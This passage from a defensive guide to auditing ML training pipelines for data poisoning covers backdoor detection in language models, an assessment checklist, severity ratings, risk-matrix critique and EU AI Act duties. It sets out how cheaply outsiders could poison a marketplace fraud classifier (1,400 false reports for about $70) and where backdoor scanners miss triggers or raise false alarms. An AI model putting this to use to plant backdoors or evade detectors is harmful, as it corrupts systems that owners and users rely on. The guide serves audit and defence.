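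Some scans need only the model's answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed a model's output back to it as input and found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts. If attempts were independent, a tester would need about 137 for a 95% chance of finding one. Clean models produced false alarms in 0.17% of attempts, so 137 attempts would raise a false alarm on about one clean model in five. The detection rate varied between models, so 137 may be too few for some.

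Scans of a model's weights can mistake harmless differences for backdoors. The scan in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored model in the paper, but at first it also flagged two of six clean ones, which had been trained at a lower learning rate than the others. Adjusting for the size of the changes made in training removed these false alarms. Another scanner, in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), correctly identified three backdoored models but also rated all five clean ones suspicious, so an owner would have to investigate every model it scanned.

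All these evaluations except Nelson's used language models, so they are weak evidence about a fraud classifier. The marketplace can use its staged test to measure its own filters, because the team knows which records are false. Suppose a filter catches half of the 1,400 false records and wrongly flags 5% of the 140,000 honest ones. It would remove 700 false records and 7,000 honest ones, so only one flagged record in 11 would be false. The team should then retrain on the remaining records and measure the errors again, because halving the number of false records may not halve their effect.

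## Rating the findings and writing the report

After the staged test, the assessors have about twenty answers about the marketplace, each with an evidence grade. They must decide which ones matter and tell the owner what to fix first.

### The complete checklist

"Nobody knows" is a failing answer in every row. If the owner gives a good answer but can't supply the evidence in the third column, the assessors should mark the question as unanswered.

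| Area | Question | Evidence required | Failing answer | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Which channels feed the training set? | Trace back from the live model, with record counts that add up | Some records have no known source | Leave those records out |
| Ingestion | What could reject a record in each channel? | Live settings and marker records | Nothing, or a check that only logs a warning | Hold unverified records before training |
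| Ingestion | Do ratings, clicks or the model's own outputs affect what it learns? | Training code and a trace of the labels | The model's verdicts become labels | Exclude those labels |
| Ingestion | Who reads the rejected inputs? | Last week's rejects and the reader's name | Nobody | Assign a reader |
| Ingestion | Who can write to retrieval stores and assistant memory? | Live settings and a harmless false fact | Anyone, with effects on every user | Restrict writing |
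| Contributors | How many accounts can one person open? | Attempts to open several test accounts | As many as they like | Strengthen the sign-up check |
| Contributors | Does the rate cap work on every route? | One report too many on each route | One route has no cap | Enforce the cap in the shared service |
| Contributors | What would a harmful number of records cost? | Cost estimate from logs and test reports | Less than an attacker could earn | Hold reports and discard those from closed accounts |
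| Contributors | Where do suppliers get their data? | Contract and supplier's evidence | A public form | Quarantine and sample each delivery |
| Updates | How soon can a record affect the live model? | Schedule, release log and marker times | Before anyone could check it | Delay unverified records |
| Updates | How long can a record keep affecting it? | Dates in the manifest, and whether training loads an earlier model | Indefinitely | Keep a clean model to retrain from |
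| Updates | What can block a release? | A broken model sent through an isolated copy | The gate only sends an email | Make the gate block |
| Updates | Can contributors influence the test set? | Source of the test labels | Yes | Build a separate trusted set |
| Updates | Can the team return to a clean model? | Timed rollback drill | Every stored model is too recent | Keep one model a month |
| Provenance | Can the team trace a record to its source? | Random sample of 300 records | The trail ends at the cleaning program | Keep the original record number |
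| Provenance | Can it find every model that learned from a bad source? | Timed forward trace | Not before the next release | Store the dataset's hash with each model |
| Provenance | Does training stop if the data has changed? | One altered character in an isolated copy | The job runs as usual | Check the hash before each run |
| Internal access | Who can change data, labels, code and models? | Exported effective permissions | More people than the documents list | Close old accounts and remove unused permissions |
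| Internal access | Can one person change both the training data and the test set? | Permissions and a harmless write | Yes | Give the test set to someone else |
| Internal access | Do keys or shared links bypass the permissions? | Search of notebooks, logs and links | A working key in a notebook | Cancel and replace it |
| Internal access | Does an unusual change alert somebody in time? | Weekend change to a dummy file | Nobody notices before the next release | Put someone on duty for alerts |

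Some failures matter much less than others. For example, a company that retrains once a year on its own laboratory measurements could lack a rate cap without being in any danger.

### Turning an answer into a rating

Six facts determine how serious a finding is. The last column gives them for the marketplace's user reports, using the invented figures from the staged test.

| Fact | What to record | User reports |
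|---|---|---|
| Reach | Who could exploit the weakness | Anyone with an email address |
| Volume | How much data they could add, and how much changes the model | 1,400 records for $70; 1,400 is enough |
| Time to release | Shortest delay before a record affects the live model | Three hours |
| Time to detection | How long the attack would go unnoticed | Ten days (assumed) |
| Time to repair | Delay between discovery and a clean, up-to-date model | One day if the team can identify the false records, otherwise about seven |
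| Harm | Who suffers, and how much | Honest sellers lose sales |

The assessors can combine the times to estimate how long users would have a poisoned model:

days exposed = days to detection + days to repair − days to first poisoned release

If the first poisoned model goes live after one day, this is 10 + 1 − 1 = 10 days. Suppose a rival brand has 50 genuine listings a day. In the staged test, 1,400 false records raised the share of genuine listings marked as fraudulent from 2% to 38%, so the attack could block up to 10 × 50 × 0.36 = 180 extra listings. At $40 each, that is $7,200 in lost sales, from an attack that costs about $100 over the ten days. The true loss would be smaller, because the training window takes a week to fill with false records and only the last four days would have the full effect.

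Some teams score each fact from 1 to 5 and add up the scores. This can give silly results. A weakness that nobody could exploit would get 1 for reach, but if everything else were at its worst, it would still score 26 out of 30. It is better to define each rating in words:

- Critical: almost any outsider could cheaply add enough data to harm other people, and the poisoned model would go live before anyone noticed.
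- High: somebody could realistically do the same harm, but would need a lot of money, patience or a trusted position.
- Medium: the weakness doesn't let bad data in, but it makes an attack harder to notice or repair.
- Low: only the attacker would suffer, or a staged test with enough runs found no effect at any volume an attacker could reach.

The marketplace's user reports are rated critical. The moderators' permission to relabel any record is rated high rather than critical, because an attacker would first need a moderator's login. The missing history of the purchased feed is rated medium. If nobody has tested how much poisoned data it would take to change the model, the assessors should estimate the amount and mark the rating as provisional.

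Quick repairs can come before repairs for higher-rated findings. For example, the owner should close the two former moderators' accounts on the first day, even though the user reports have the higher rating.

### Microsoft's ratings and the problem with risk matrices

Microsoft has rated data poisoning quite differently across several documents. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called it the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there were no standard ways to detect or prevent it and many developers depended on unchecked public data. They rated targeted poisoning "critical" and compared it to an intruder who stays hidden on a network. They rated indiscriminate poisoning one level lower, as "important".

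The sample matrix in Microsoft's risk assessment is much less alarming, rating poisoning as high impact but low in likelihood and exploitability, while evasion rates high on both likelihood and exploitability. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, since a rare attack can still be the greatest threat if it does enough damage and nobody can stop it. But an owner who copied the matrix would probably put poisoning near the bottom of the list.

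The matrix is poorly suited to rating the marketplace. Microsoft says likelihood depends mainly on whether attackers can access the model and whether attack techniques are available. For poisoning, access to the training data matters more, and anyone who opens a marketplace account has it.

A third scheme helps Microsoft's security staff sort vulnerability reports. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) counts poisoning as a vulnerability only if someone can demonstrate an effect on the final model that would not occur without the poisoning. Microsoft's severity table then rates the vulnerability critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or produces content they see, and low if only the attacker is affected.

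The distinction between harming others and harming oneself is sensible. Requiring a demonstration suits a company that needs to discard weak reports from outside researchers. It is too strict for an owner reviewing their own pipeline, because a team that had never run a staged test could conclude that it had no vulnerability.

More generally, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices can give the higher rating to the smaller risk, especially when the rare events are also the severe ones. Suppose a matrix rates any chance below 20% a year and any loss below $100,000 as low. An 18% chance of losing $90,000 is low on both scales, so it gets a low rating. A 2% chance of losing $110,000 is low on one scale and high on the other, so it gets a medium rating. Yet the expected loss is $16,200 in the first case and $2,200 in the second.

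Cox also objected that the categories are a poor basis for deciding what to spend on repairs. Defenders of matrices can reply that most organisations don't have reliable numbers to multiply, and that filling in a matrix together reveals disagreements. Microsoft presents its matrix as a starting point and suggests that security architects, machine-learning engineers and red-team members draw up their own. These are reasonable arguments for filling in a matrix as a group, but they don't make the resulting ranking correct. Ratings in words can have the same fault, so the assessors should print the six facts beside each rating to show the owner what it is based on.

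### How likely is an attack?

The main argument for rating the likelihood low is that few attacks have been confirmed. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. About half (49.6%) rated the likelihood of an attack on their systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. Only two (1.4%) described a case of poisoning they had encountered. One gave hardly any detail, and the other said that a partner company's labelling staff felt threatened by automation and had stalled or sabotaged the work.

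Participants who considered poisoning irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders couldn't get at their training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) partly supports this reason. Access to training data was often restricted in the organisations it covered, and the paper criticises poisoning research for assuming that attackers can alter unrealistically large shares of the data.

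The opposing case is that attacks are cheap and victims may not notice them. Buying expired domains to control part of a large image dataset cost less than $60 a year, and the filters in recent tests often missed poison that resembled ordinary data. The survey's 1.4% would mean a true figure of about 1.6% if organisations noticed nine attacks in ten, but 14% if they noticed only one in ten. Nobody knows the detection rate, so the survey can't show how common attacks really are.

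The study by Grosse and colleagues has other limits. They recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and only 28.7% reported knowing about attacks on machine learning. Some incidents were hard to classify. One participant described a malware detector that got worse because a single family of malware dominated its training data. This looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

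A low likelihood rating may well be right for the average organisation, but the assessors should ask whether the usual reasons for it apply to the pipeline they are rating. They don't apply at the marketplace, where outsiders supply most of the training data and fraudsters can make money by changing what the classifier accepts. The model also retrains every night, and *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) describes poisoning as particularly relevant to models that keep learning from new data.

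### One finding written out

The assessors' finding on user reports might read as follows:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | User reports enter nightly training without a check of their source or content. |
| Consequence | For about $70, an outsider could add 1,400 false records to a training window and cause the classifier to reject a rival's genuine listings. |
| Evidence from tests | Marker reports from the website and the mobile app reached the training manifest. On an isolated copy, 1,400 false records raised wrong rejections from 2% to 38%. |
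| Evidence from configuration | The only limit is 10 reports a day for each account. |
| Evidence from statements | The fraud team estimates that an account costs $2. |
| Unanswered | How long the team would take to notice an attack. |
| Rating | Critical. |
| First repair | Within two weeks, the pipeline owner holds all reports for five days and discards those from accounts closed in the meantime. |
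| Second repair | Within three months, the customer-service team adds a sign-up check that raises the price of an account to about $20. |
| Retest | Two test accounts each file a report through the website and the app, and the team closes one account on the second day. After the hold, only the other account's reports should appear in the manifest. |
| Remaining risk | Patient attackers, and groups of angry sellers with genuine accounts. |

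The entry grades each piece of evidence separately because some of it is weaker than the rest. The account price is the weakest, but even if it doubled, the attack would cost only $140, so the rating doesn't depend on it. If a doubtful figure could change a rating, the assessors should say so and try to get better evidence before publishing.

A repair needs an owner, a date and a description specific enough to test. "Improve data validation" has none of these. The retest should also check for side effects. Here, it should confirm that the open account's reports still reach training, because a hold that discarded every report would pass a test of whether the closed account's reports were kept out.

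*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the research organisation MITRE, defines residual risk as what remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. Someone must then decide whether to accept it, insure against it or do more. Both repairs together would raise an attacker's upfront cost to about $3,000, so the assessors could lower the rating from critical to high. They shouldn't close the finding, because a group of genuine sellers would still pay nothing. A named manager should sign for that risk and set a date to reconsider it.

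The report should open with a page for the person who controls the budget, listing the critical and high findings with their repairs. The scope, dates, software versions and unanswered questions come next, followed by the findings in full. The full findings should include controls that passed, so that nobody later removes one thinking it does nothing. Only people who need the full version to make repairs should receive it, because it explains how to poison the classifier and what that would cost.

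### When to review again

The annual review is a minimum, because some changes can make its findings out of date within a day. Most of these changes require the assessors to repeat only part of the work.

The questions on ingestion, contributors and provenance need answers for every new channel or vendor before its first record reaches training, even if the vendor replaces an existing feed with data in the same format. If the marketplace bought a second feed of 5,000 records a day, its supplier would provide 20% of the training data, more than the moderators provide now.

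Releases and rollback need to be reassessed when the update interval gets shorter. Suppose the marketplace keeps its last eleven models, enough to recover from an attack that goes unnoticed for ten days. If it switched to hourly releases and still kept eleven, the oldest model would be less than half a day old.

Other triggers for a review are easier to miss. If the marketplace started using the classifier's score to freeze sellers' payments, a wrong verdict would do much more harm, and the assessors would need to rate every finding again even though the pipeline hadn't changed. A reorganisation can change who has write access, and an engineer who overrides the release gate may have found a fault in it. Any suspected attack should also prompt a review.

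People forget to report changes, so the marketplace should set the training job to stop if a source isn't on the approved list. The error message can say whom to contact for a review.

### The duty under EU law

The EU's AI Act will make protection against data poisoning a legal duty for some systems. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change what the systems do or how well they work. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the article lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that providers must address, where appropriate, with technical solutions to prevent, detect and respond to them.

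The duty covers only high-risk systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems that pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or rights in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The marketplace's fraud classifier probably isn't high-risk, but software that used the same pipeline to rank job applicants probably would be. The owner should ask a lawyer, since the answer depends on the system's purpose rather than how it learns.

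The Act requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, and Nolte and colleagues point out that it allows an acceptable residual risk. They also note that Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, whereas the rule on accidental errors requires organisational measures as well. It is unclear whether providers must also guard against attacks with organisational measures, such as requiring two people to approve a change. An assessor should recommend them anyway, because technical controls do little to stop a moderator who abuses legitimate access.

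Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The marketplace's automatic closures form such a loop.

These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). One reason for the changes was a delay in preparing the technical standards meant to tell providers how to comply.

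A high-risk system on the market before the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether ordinary nightly retraining counts as a significant design change is a question for lawyers, but a provider that adds a new channel or starts learning from live feedback should at least ask whether that counts. The dated findings and retests from a pipeline review would then help show what the provider had done about poisoning.
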